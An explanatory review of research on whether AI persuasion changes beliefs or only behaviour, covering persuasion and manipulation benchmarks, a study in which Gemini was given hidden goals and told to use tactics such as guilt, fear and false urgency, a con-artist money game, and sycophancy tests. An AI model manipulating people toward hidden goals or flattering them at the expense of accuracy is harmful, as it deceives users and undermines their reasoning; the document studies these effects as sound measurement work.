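# Whether AI persuasion changes what people believe or only what they do, and how to measure the difference

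## What can change when an AI persuades someone

AI persuasion is the use of text from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, to change what people think or do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of experimental work made public between January 2022 and October 2025, defines persuasion as any intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. Most experiments measure only beliefs or attitudes, by asking people to rate a statement or a policy a few minutes after the conversation.

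Suppose a woman in Britain spends ten minutes chatting with an AI system instructed to persuade her to support electoral reform. Before the chat, she rates the proposal that seats in parliament should match how people vote 5 out of 7. Afterwards she rates it 6, then signs a real petition for it with her name and email address. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure with nearly 15,000 UK adults in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*.

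Suppose a woman talks with an AI about voting reform, then says she supports it and signs a form backing it. Several things could explain this. She may have learned how votes turn into seats, and so hold a new belief. She may simply like the proposal more. She may have come to care more about fair representation than about stable governments, and so rank voting systems differently. Her views may not have changed at all, and she may be giving a polite answer. Or she may have favoured reform for years, but never been asked to sign anything. More than one of these may be true. The difference matters because a polite answer could be gone by the evening, while a new belief might still be there at the next election.

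### Belief, attitude, preference, intention, behaviour

A *belief* is what a person takes to be true, with some degree of confidence. For example, a man who eats red meat most days may think it 60% likely that the habit is bad for his heart. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation, such as his view that cutting down would be good. A *preference* is how he ranks options given what he believes about them. Offered steak or lentils, he chooses steak. An *intention* is a decision to act, which *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) calls a "self-instruction". He might intend to eat no red meat on weekdays. *Behaviour* is what he does, such as what he eats on Tuesday.

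A person's beliefs, preferences and behavior can each change without the others changing. If a man's doctor tells him that eating meat is riskier than he thought, he may switch to lentils while caring about health and taste exactly as much as before. People can also change their beliefs about meat and still like it. Karakaş and Jaeger, whose experiment Noels and colleagues describe, found that a conversation with a language model weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is "necessary" or "natural" but did not shift the view that it is "nice" or "normal".

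That result looks more important in light of the distinction psychologists draw between instrumental attitudes (is this healthy or worthwhile?) and experiential ones (is it pleasant?). In a meta-analysis that Conner and Norman cite, experiential attitudes correlated with behaviour at .30 and instrumental ones at .19. If the meat result holds more widely, a chatbot that argues from facts would be best at changing instrumental attitudes, which are less closely tied to behaviour. This conjecture is tentative because it combines findings from two separate literatures.

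### Kelman's three processes

*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) separated three ways in which a person can accept influence. The first, compliance, includes agreeing only to be polite. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) recalls the doctoral work that led the social psychologist Herbert Kelman to the problem. Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their opinions, and then wrote essays giving their own views. Pupils who had strong encouragement and a sure reward for siding with the speaker conformed more in their essays. Those with a freer choice changed their private opinions more, even when their essays disagreed with the speaker.

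*Compliance* is saying or doing what someone wants without coming to agree with it. People comply to gain reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and the influence comes from whoever controls these. Kelman expected the new behaviour to appear only when that person could observe it, and to stop once the rewards no longer seemed to depend on it.

In *identification*, people adopt a view to maintain a relationship, with a group or with someone they find attractive, that is part of how they see themselves. They believe the view and hold it even without an audience, but they show it only when the relationship is on their mind, and it weakens when the relationship stops being satisfying.

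*Internalisation* means adopting a view as one's own, so that it holds when nobody is watching or asking. The view fits values the person already has and typically comes from a source they find credible. It shows whenever those values are relevant, though competing values or the pressure of a situation can override it on a given occasion. The person can also abandon the view if they decide that something else serves the same values better.

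Kelman tested the scheme on Black college freshmen. Each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation, with a speaker who came across as powerful, attractive, credible, or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one when the speaker could see their answers, one when the speaker was only on their minds, and one when neither was true. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when the speaker could see their answers. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed it whenever the speaker was on their minds, and those who heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires. If Kelman had used only the first questionnaire, these three groups would have looked much the same.

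Someone who rates a policy on a paid survey, seconds after a chatbot has argued for it, is in a similar position to Kelman's students when they answered the first questionnaire. Kelman argued that researchers need to know the nature and depth of a change before they can predict what people will do.

### Four outcomes

Whether a person's view changed and whether their behaviour changed are separate questions, which gives four possible outcomes.

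| | Behaviour changed | Behaviour did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief or attitude changed | Parents use a vaccine chatbot, learn more about vaccines and book a vaccination | A doubter leaves a chat about a petition more favourable to it and does not sign |
| Belief or attitude did not change | A long-standing supporter signs after the chat, with the same opinion as before | An assistant quietly pushes a policy for weeks; the user's views and actions stay as they were |

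The vaccine example comes from *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a trial in China. Over two weeks, 7.1% of parents with access to the chatbot had their daughters vaccinated against human papillomavirus or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents without it. Parents with the chatbot also scored higher on vaccine literacy. The other parents received only usual care, so the trial cannot show whether parents acted because of what they learned or whether two weeks of attention to the subject was enough.

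Both petition examples come from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not previously supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Some of their persuasion strategies increased signing without a significant change in attitudes. The evidence on quiet pushing comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with an assistant that slipped in support for a universal basic income during ordinary use. Its finding is about views, and the petition results give reason not to assume that behaviour was also unaffected.

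### What a survey answer leaves open

A rating that goes from 5 to 6 is not enough to place a person in a cell, most obviously because it doesn't measure behaviour, which is needed to determine the column.

A change in someone's answers after a persuasive message is weaker evidence of what changed than it looks. Festinger (1964), in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, raised the possibility that such answers are "lip service" from people who don't want to seem unreasonable to the experimenter. Psychologists now use the term "demand effect" for a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researcher wants. Festinger doubted that this could be the main explanation, or that it could explain differences between experimental conditions. The second doubt seems too quick, because one version of a message can make the wanted answer more obvious than another.

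Even sincere answers can give a misleading measure of belief change. In the usual study of conspiracy beliefs, participants explain their belief in their own words around the time they first rate it, and explaining a belief can reveal its weaknesses. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that the first rating, and so the measured change, may depend on whether participants explain the belief before or after rating it. Its experiments vary the order to test this.

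### The basic experiment

In the standard design, participants first give a rating. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to a persuasive conversation or a *control conversation*, which is a chat with an AI on an unrelated topic. In the petition experiments, that topic was fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Everyone then gives the rating again, and some studies also give participants a chance to act. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and the average difference between them afterwards is the *treatment effect*.

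An old trial shows why a comparison group is needed. Festinger reanalysed data on mothers of babies, half of whom read a pamphlet urging them to put off toilet training until the child was 24 months old. Among mothers who had started training by a year later, those who read the pamphlet had at first raised the age they recommended by 2.3 months. They began training 1.2 months later than they had originally advised, while mothers who never saw the pamphlet began 2.0 months later than they had. Without the second group, the pamphlet would have looked modestly successful, but mothers delayed training even without it, and it had no visible effect on what they did.

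Researchers sometimes leave out the control group. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) did so because earlier studies using the same method had found essentially no belief change after a chat about an unrelated topic. That reason is defensible when the outcome is a rating repeated within one sitting, but it would be a poor one when the outcome is an action such as signing a petition, because some people would sign without being persuaded.

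Studies usually report effects on actions in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. They often report effects on ratings in *standard deviation units* (SD), which divide the effect by the normal spread of answers so that readers can compare results from a 7-point scale with results from a 100-point one. For example, a single open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 SD in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

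In an invented example, a thousand people in two groups of 500 rate a petition's aim from 1 to 7. The ratings have a standard deviation of 2.0, and 200 people in each group already support the aim.

| Invented numbers | Persuasive chat | Control chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating before | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Average rating after | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Signed, all 500 | 150 (30%) | 90 (18%) | 12 percentage points |
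| Signed, 200 prior supporters | 110 | 60 | 50 people |
| Signed, 300 others | 40 | 30 | 10 people |

The treatment effect is 0.4 points on ratings, or 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.20 SD, and 12 percentage points on signing, or 60 extra signatures. These averages don't show that the chatbot got people to sign by changing their minds. Suppose that, compared with the control group, ratings rose by 0.1 points among the 200 prior supporters and by 0.6 among the other 300 people. The average effect is still 0.4, since (200 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.6) / 500 = 0.4, but 50 of the 60 extra signatures came from the supporters, whose opinions barely moved. Supporters start near the top of the scale, with little room to rise, and that alone could produce such a pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues checked their real data for this problem and concluded that it did not explain their result.

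### Attitudes and actions before AI

One of the oldest findings in social psychology is that people's opinions and conduct are only loosely connected. In the early 1930s Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and nearly every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. When he later wrote to ask the same places whether they would accept Chinese guests, almost all said no. A critic noted that whoever answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of such studies and concluded that correlations between attitudes and actions are "rarely above .30, and often are near zero" (quoted in Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, 2021). A correlation of .30 means that differences in attitude account for about 9% of the differences in behaviour.

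Later work found a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour. In meta-analyses collected by Ajzen and colleagues, the average correlation between the two ranges from .36 to .51, and Conner and Norman found .30 across 426 studies that measured the behaviour afterwards. Earlier results were weaker partly because researchers asked about a general attitude and then observed one specific act. Two people equally fond of their church may show it differently, one by giving money and the other by organising a picnic.

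In a study of students facing a proposed graduation exam, attitudes to the exam correlated at .34 to .43 with single acts, such as signing a petition against it, and at .60 with several acts combined. Among the students with the most at stake, the correlations for single acts were .60 to .74. Signing a petition after a chat with an AI is also a single act, often for a cause in which the signer has little at stake, so people's attitude ratings would not fully predict whether they sign, even if every rating were honest.

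The evidence so far concerns attitudes people already hold, not whether changing an attitude changes behaviour. In 1964 Festinger could find only three studies relevant to that second question, and none were encouraging. He guessed that a new opinion fades or stays isolated unless something in the person's surroundings changes to support it. The evidence is better now. Conner and Norman report a meta-analysis of 87 interventions that succeeded in shifting attitudes, by 0.47 SD on average; behaviour shifted by 0.38 SD. In 47 experiments that raised intentions by 0.66 SD, behaviour shifted by 0.36 SD. These averages leave out attempts that failed to change attitudes or intentions, and an intervention that changes an attitude may also affect behaviour by some other route. There is a hint of such a route in 15 further experiments, where intentions hardly moved (0.07 SD) but behaviour still shifted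 by 0.20 SD.

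## What persuasion benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that gives different AI models comparable scores. Researchers score persuasion by counting manipulative tactics in what a model writes, by having the model try to persuade another model that plays a person, or by having it try to persuade real people, which is the only method that involves anyone whose mind could change.

### Counting tactics

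*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for six "dark patterns", ways they might work against their users, such as favouring their developer's products, posing as a friend, or altering the meaning of a text while summarising it. The researchers wrote some prompts meant to provoke each pattern and had language models generate the rest, for a total of 660. Fourteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered every prompt once, and three language models judged whether each of the 9,240 answers contained the pattern. A model's score is the share of its answers judged to contain the pattern. Scores averaged 48% and ranged from 30% to 61%.

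The 48% comes from prompts that the researchers designed to bring the patterns out, so it is not a rate for ordinary use. It also combines very different behaviors. Altered summaries and rewrites appeared in 79% of the answers to prompts about them, and sycophancy in 13%. Another category, harmful generation, includes criminal advice, which need not influence the user's opinions.

In a test like this, researchers observe text but no readers, so they can only infer whether the text would sway anyone. Noels and colleagues excluded from their survey of persuasion any study that measures only the text and not a recipient's response.

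*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to conversations. GPT-4o played a user with a set personality and psychological weak points, and 13 models in turn played the assistant, with a hidden instruction about its main objective. After four turns, GPT-4o also rated the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, using the assistant's written reasoning as well as its replies. The researchers also scored how well the simulated user resisted, and found a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and resistance.

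That correlation doesn't establish that a tactic count is a good measure of influence. It comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario, and averaging over 200 conversations at a time hides most of the variation between them. The user being influenced was also played by GPT-4o rather than a person.

### Persuading a simulated user

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published tests, including OpenAI's game MakeMePay. In the paper's version of the game, the model under test plays a con artist and GPT-4.1-mini plays a target with $100. They talk for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the target gives money or withdraws. A program searches the target's replies for a payment, and the score is the average payment in dollars over 250 games. In another test, the model tries to persuade a simulated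 person to eat less meat, and the score is the change in that person's answers to a questionnaire about intentions.

Here researchers observe the replies of GPT-4.1-mini, which has no money to lose and does not eat meat. To draw conclusions about human beliefs from these replies, they have to infer both that people would respond as the model did and that people's responses would reflect what they believe.

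The tests rank models differently. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran all nine on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.25 across the eight tests with reliable scores, and 0.00 among the five most advanced models.

Scores on manipulation tests depend partly on willingness, because some models won't do some of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of the five tests of honest argument, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused to play one of those three at all. Another manipulation test asks models to support a false claim with misleading evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did support the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%.

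How a benchmark treats refusals can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A declines 80 of 100 manipulative tasks and succeeds in 18 of the other 20, while model B attempts all 100 and succeeds in 60. A scores 18% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they are excluded, while B scores 60% either way. Counting refusals shows how the models perform for the public, while excluding them comes closer to showing what A could do if someone removed its safeguards.

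### Persuading real people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on people. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, this was their support for a policy such as live facial recognition by the police, their preferred split of money between a safe fund and a risky one, or their preference between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three arms. Under *explicit steering*, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had a hidden goal but no instruction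 to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the third arm, participants used no AI and instead turned over six *flip cards* with arguments that favoured one side.

After the cards, or a chat of at least five exchanges, everyone gave their view again. The researchers recorded two kinds of belief change. A belief "flipped" if someone who initially disagreed with the persuader crossed the midpoint of the scale. It "strengthened" if someone who started out neutral or on the persuader's side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end. So a move from 49 to 51 can count as a change, while a move from 60 to 79 does not.

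Each participant then had two chances to act. In the policy studies, they could agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their investment plan. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned at the end.

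In a study like this, researchers observe real people's ratings and choices. They still have to infer what those people believe, but they can do so from the people's own answers.

### Propensity and efficacy

*Propensity* is how often a model uses a given tactic, and *efficacy* is how much people change as a result of talking with it. Akbulut and colleagues measured both. For propensity, they used a language model to check Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. The table shows these counts alongside the outcomes from the same studies, as percentages calculated from the published participant numbers.

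| Policy studies | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | no AI |
| Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

In one of the three subjects, replies with manipulative cues were more than three times as common under explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI arms. Across all three subjects, 3 of the 12 outcomes differed significantly, and explicit steering had the larger effect on each. These were strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. No behaviour differed significantly.

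How often a model uses persuasive tactics (its propensity) needs to be measured separately from how well those tactics work (their efficacy). Someone who saw only the tactic counts would think one version of Gemini was far more dangerous than the other, but people came away from both with similar opinions.

The tactics could still have an effect despite this result. The gap in signing between the AI arms was 1.6 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −2.4 to 5.5. The top of that range is most of the 6.7-point gap between explicit steering and the cards. About 70% of replies under explicit steering contained no cue, which would dilute any effect. The cue counts are also uncertain, because the judging model was right about 95% of clear examples but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of hard cases.

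Akbulut and colleagues also found that some cues were associated with belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less of it, while attacks on an out-group and doubts about sources such as the news media were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the differences, since Gemini may have used fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

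*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also found little or no correlation between transcript scores and belief change, using a different model and different detectors. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example on loneliness or investing. In some versions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as making the user depend on it. The researchers scored the transcripts with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and rating persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14. The researchers did not find in people the strong link that Yue and colleagues found with a simulated user.

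### A petition that follows the answer

The petition in the DeepMind study is a weaker measure of behaviour than it looks. Akbulut and colleagues report that the petition always matched the view the participant had just given, so people who ended up in favour of facial recognition saw a petition supporting it.

Signing therefore depends on the belief answer. If a participant moved the slider out of politeness, the petition changed too. Nobody could sign a petition for the policy while still opposing it, so this kind of behaviour change without belief change could not appear in the results.

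The paper's list of metrics describes the outcome differently, as signing a petition that fits the model's goal. In an invented example, 200 people oppose a policy. Half talk with a model that favours it, and half see cards that favour it. In both groups, 40% sign whichever petition they see.

| Invented numbers | Chat (100 people) | Cards (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Say they now support the policy | 40 | 20 |
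| Say they still oppose it | 60 | 80 |
| Sign the petition in favour | 16 | 8 |
| Sign the petition against | 24 | 32 |
| Sign either petition | 40 | 40 |

The chat doubled the number of signatures for the model's side compared with the cards, but only because people's slider answers determined which petition they saw. It had no more effect than the cards on the total number of signatures. By either measure, the chat did not make people readier to act on their views.

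The finance and health tasks have a similar design, since the offers concerned the plan or supplement the participant had just chosen. They measure how far people will back a choice they have stated, and some participants gave up money to do so. A petition that takes the same position for everyone, regardless of what they have just answered, would better test whether behaviour changed separately from belief.

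### Odds ratios against flip cards

Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios. The odds of an action are the number of people who took it divided by the number who did not. Under explicit steering, 481 people agreed to sign and 712 did not, which gives odds of 0.68. With flip cards, 409 agreed and 809 did not, which gives odds of 0.51. The ratio of the two, calculated before rounding, is 1.34. The share of people who agreed was 34% with flip cards and 40% under explicit steering, which is an increase of about a fifth, not 34%.

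An odds ratio clearly above 1 shows that talking with Gemini had more effect than reading six one-sided cards. It does not show how much the conversation changed people compared with no persuasion, because the cards were persuasive too. It also cannot separate the effect of Gemini's arguments from that of the chat format, since any chat may hold people's attention better than cards. A control conversation on an unrelated topic would have dealt with both problems better.

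The cards also worked much better in some subjects than in others, and this distorts comparisons between subjects.

| Belief strengthened | Explicit steering | Flip cards | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49% | 17% | 4.76 |
| Health | 59% | 58% | 1.04 |

Most of the contrast between Gemini's odds ratios for finance and health, which make it look far more persuasive about finance, comes from the cards. A larger share of people strengthened their view after talking with Gemini about health, but the tasks differ, so the raw percentages are not a fair comparison either. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the health cards did well because they looked like reviews from other users, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views. They also suspect that Gemini's safety guardrails made its health conversations less engaging. Participants found it less knowledgeable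 and more repetitive on that topic.

In policy and health, participants in India were more willing to act than those in the UK and US, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. That comparison pools all three arms, so it may reflect how people in each country respond to such offers with or without an AI.

### Predicting and imitating changes of mind

Studies with thousands of participants are expensive, and some tests would be unethical to run on people. It would help if language models could predict how people will respond, or respond in their place.

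Shen and colleagues had four models predict each person's final rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the conversation transcript and the person's starting rating. The predicted and actual changes in rating correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46, a far better result than the tactic detectors produced.

The errors were still large. People's ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, up or down, so a forecast of "no change" for everyone would be off by the same amount. GPT-4o's forecasts were off by 14.3 points, DeepSeek-V3.1's by 15.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 15.9 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 16.6, so only GPT-4o clearly beat that baseline. Some of the correlation may come from the starting rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 can fall much further than they can rise. Adding details of people's background and personality made little difference. All four models are old by now, and newer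 ones may do better.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, imitate the way people update their beliefs. In the UK, 391 people rated statements on topics such as basic income on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, and rated the statements again. Six models then role-played each participant, using that person's background, personality scores and starting opinion.

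GPT-5-Mini's average final rating differed from the human average by only 0.01 points, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For a typical individual it was wrong by 0.82 points, and even the best model was wrong by 0.64. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones did, but by smaller amounts. All six models failed when they had to make up the starting opinions themselves. This casts doubt on games like MakeMePay, where the simulated target has no real person's opinion to start from.

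Talking with a chatbot differs from reading comments. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then went part of the way back.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge how human conversations and ratings looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and an ordinary simulated user scored about 65. A simulated user built around an explicit network of connected beliefs, which each argument strengthens or weakens, scored 81. That is encouraging, but the score only measures how human the simulation looks to a language model, not whether it responds as a particular person would.

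Other comparisons have mixed results. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues that found "similar slopes" for participants and their simulated twins, and one by Zhou and colleagues that found simulated users too cooperative.

A simulated user may also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing a manipulative cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They think this is probably because real and simulated participants interact differently.

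### What laws and company rules ask for

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation. Kran and colleagues describe its targets as techniques that persuade people into unwanted behaviour or deceive them into decisions. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Neither a change of belief nor a high tactic count would be enough by itself to trigger the ban.

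Dementaviciute and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Akbulut and colleagues interpret both the code and the EU AI Act as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

They define manipulation by its method, as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence that the person is free to weigh and reject. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, so counting manipulative tactics is useful even if the count doesn't predict outcomes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, also considers outcomes. Version 3.0 (2025) covers models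 that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

Harm is the hardest of these to measure, because researchers cannot ethically inflict it on participants. Akbulut and colleagues used changes in belief and small decisions as proxies. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that regulators who have to rely on such tests ask which tasks the testers used, what they told the model to do and how they scored refusals. Without these details, a low score could mean either that the model cannot manipulate people or that it can but refused.

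## What sycophancy benchmarks measure and what agreeable assistants do to users

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Unlike the persuaders in the experiments described so far, which had a position to push, a sycophantic assistant takes its position from the user. Researchers have built many tests of how sycophantic models are, but most involve no actual user.

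### How a sycophancy test works

Suppose a program asks a model which planet has the most moons, and the model correctly answers Saturn. The program then sends a prepared reply, either "I think it's Jupiter" or just "are you sure?", and records a flip if the model changes its answer. The model's score is the share of its answers that flip over hundreds of questions. Other tests put the user's opinion in the question and count how often the model's answer matches it.

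*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models changed 46% of their answers when simply asked "are you sure?", averaged across ten models and seven tasks.

These tests score only the model's answer. A real person who thought the answer was Jupiter might believe the model, look up the answer, or not care.

A flip can also correct a wrong answer. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, covers questions on mathematics and medicine. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives SycEval's overall rate of sycophancy as 58.2%, but models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Most of the flips counted as sycophantic were therefore towards the right answer.

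### Two confounds in SycEval

SycEval compares objections raised before the model answers with objections raised after. On mathematics questions, models gave way in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before the answer and 56.52% when it came after, a gap Fanous and colleagues attributed to timing.

Gupta and colleagues noticed that the scripts also differed in whether the objection named an answer. An objection that comes before the model has answered must name an alternative, because there is nothing yet to object to. At the two mildest of SycEval's four strengths, the later objection only asked whether the model was sure. The researchers wrote a later objection that does name an answer and tested it on small open models. The table shows changes, in percentage points, in how often a model adopted the answer the user was pushing.

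| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting early, when both scripts name one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer had an effect in every run. When both scripts named an answer, objecting early made models less likely to give way in three of the five runs, the opposite of SycEval's result. In Llama's free-form answers, the effect of naming was 49.5 points for the mildest objections and a few points for the two strongest kinds, where SycEval's own scripts already matched. SycEval tested commercial models, so the audit does not establish how much of the original gap came from naming.

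The other confound is the position of an instruction that exists only to make grading easier, such as "answer with the letter only". Moving it from the user's objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The wording also changed slightly, so position may not be the whole cause. In free-form answers, where the wording stayed the same, the move made Llama give way 5.1 points less often and made no difference to Qwen3-4B. A comparison between models can therefore depend on where the formatting instruction appears.

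Gupta and colleagues advise benchmark authors to check both features of their scripts and to report harmful and helpful flips separately.

### Telling deference from reasonable updating

A model may have good reason to change its answer when a user gives an opinion. If a user thinks a negotiation will fail, failure is more likely, because the user may know something about it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate such reasonable updating from deference by asking a model for the same probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a third person who has a random first name, and with the user's opinion. The change from the first answer to the second is the model's response to an opinion as evidence, and any further change for the user counts as sycophancy.

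They measure the changes in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that a move from 95% to 99% counts for more than a move from 50% to 54%. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 60% when the prompt includes no opinion, 70% when it includes a third person's opinion and 80% when it includes the user's. The log odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The total shift is 0.98, of which 0.44 would occur whoever held the opinion and 0.54 is extra for the user.

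Models differ a great deal in how much of their shift towards a user's opinion also occurs when the opinion is a third person's. Across tasks on morality, cultural norms and how conversations will end, GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.40 in total, but 0.32 of that also occurred for a third person. Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 0.55 for the user and not at all for a third person. A test that measured only the total shift would have made the two models look much more alike.

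The method treats a user and a stranger as equally good sources, but a user often knows more about their own negotiation, so some of the extra shift may be reasonable. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting a third person may hint at what the user thinks, which would hide some of the deference.

BASIL's second measure compares a model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. Suppose the model gives an outcome a 50% probability, and gives a piece of evidence an 80% probability if the outcome will happen and 40% if it won't. After seeing the evidence, it should give the outcome (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 67%. If it gives 75% and then rises to 85% to agree with the user, its error grows. If it gives 60% and rises to 65%, its error shrinks, even though it moved only to agree with the user. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns.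 Neither of BASIL's measures needs a known right answer, so researchers can use them on moral questions, where flip counts are hard to interpret.

### Why counting switched sides misses the effect

Sycophancy is a hard case because its most likely effect is to strengthen views people already hold. In an invented example, 100 people rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an assistant that agrees with each of them.

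| Invented numbers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, 50 supporters | 70 | 80 |
| Average rating, 50 opponents | 30 | 20 |
| Average rating, all 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Average distance from the midpoint | 20 | 30 |
| Gap between supporters and opponents | 40 | 60 |

Nobody switched sides and the overall average did not move, so a standard analysis would show no effect. Even Akbulut and colleagues' count of "strengthened" beliefs would exclude a move from 70 to 80, because that is only a third of the distance from 70 to the end of the scale.

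*Extremity*, the distance from the midpoint, does detect it. So does confidence, which can rise even when the rating doesn't change. For example, a person who stays at 70 may go from fairly sure to certain. Researchers can also measure whether people still want to hear the other side, and whether their choices move further in the direction they were already leaning. Measuring changes in extremity and choices requires knowing where each person started, and a measurement from before the chat also makes confidence and the wish to hear the other side easier to interpret.

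### Political discussions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured how extreme and how certain people's attitudes were in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate their view, one instructed to question it, or one given no instructions. A control group talked with GPT-4o about owning dogs and cats.

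Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and questioning chatbots did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models had no effect on attitudes, so the effects came from the special instructions. In the third experiment, some chatbots offered facts and others only agreed or disagreed. The changes in extremity and certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts, while how much people enjoyed the chat depended mainly on validation.

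Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the same four assistants, all GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions, on benchmarks and then with people. On one benchmark, a scripted user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. In the human study, 200 Americans each discussed stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, for up to seven turns per topic.

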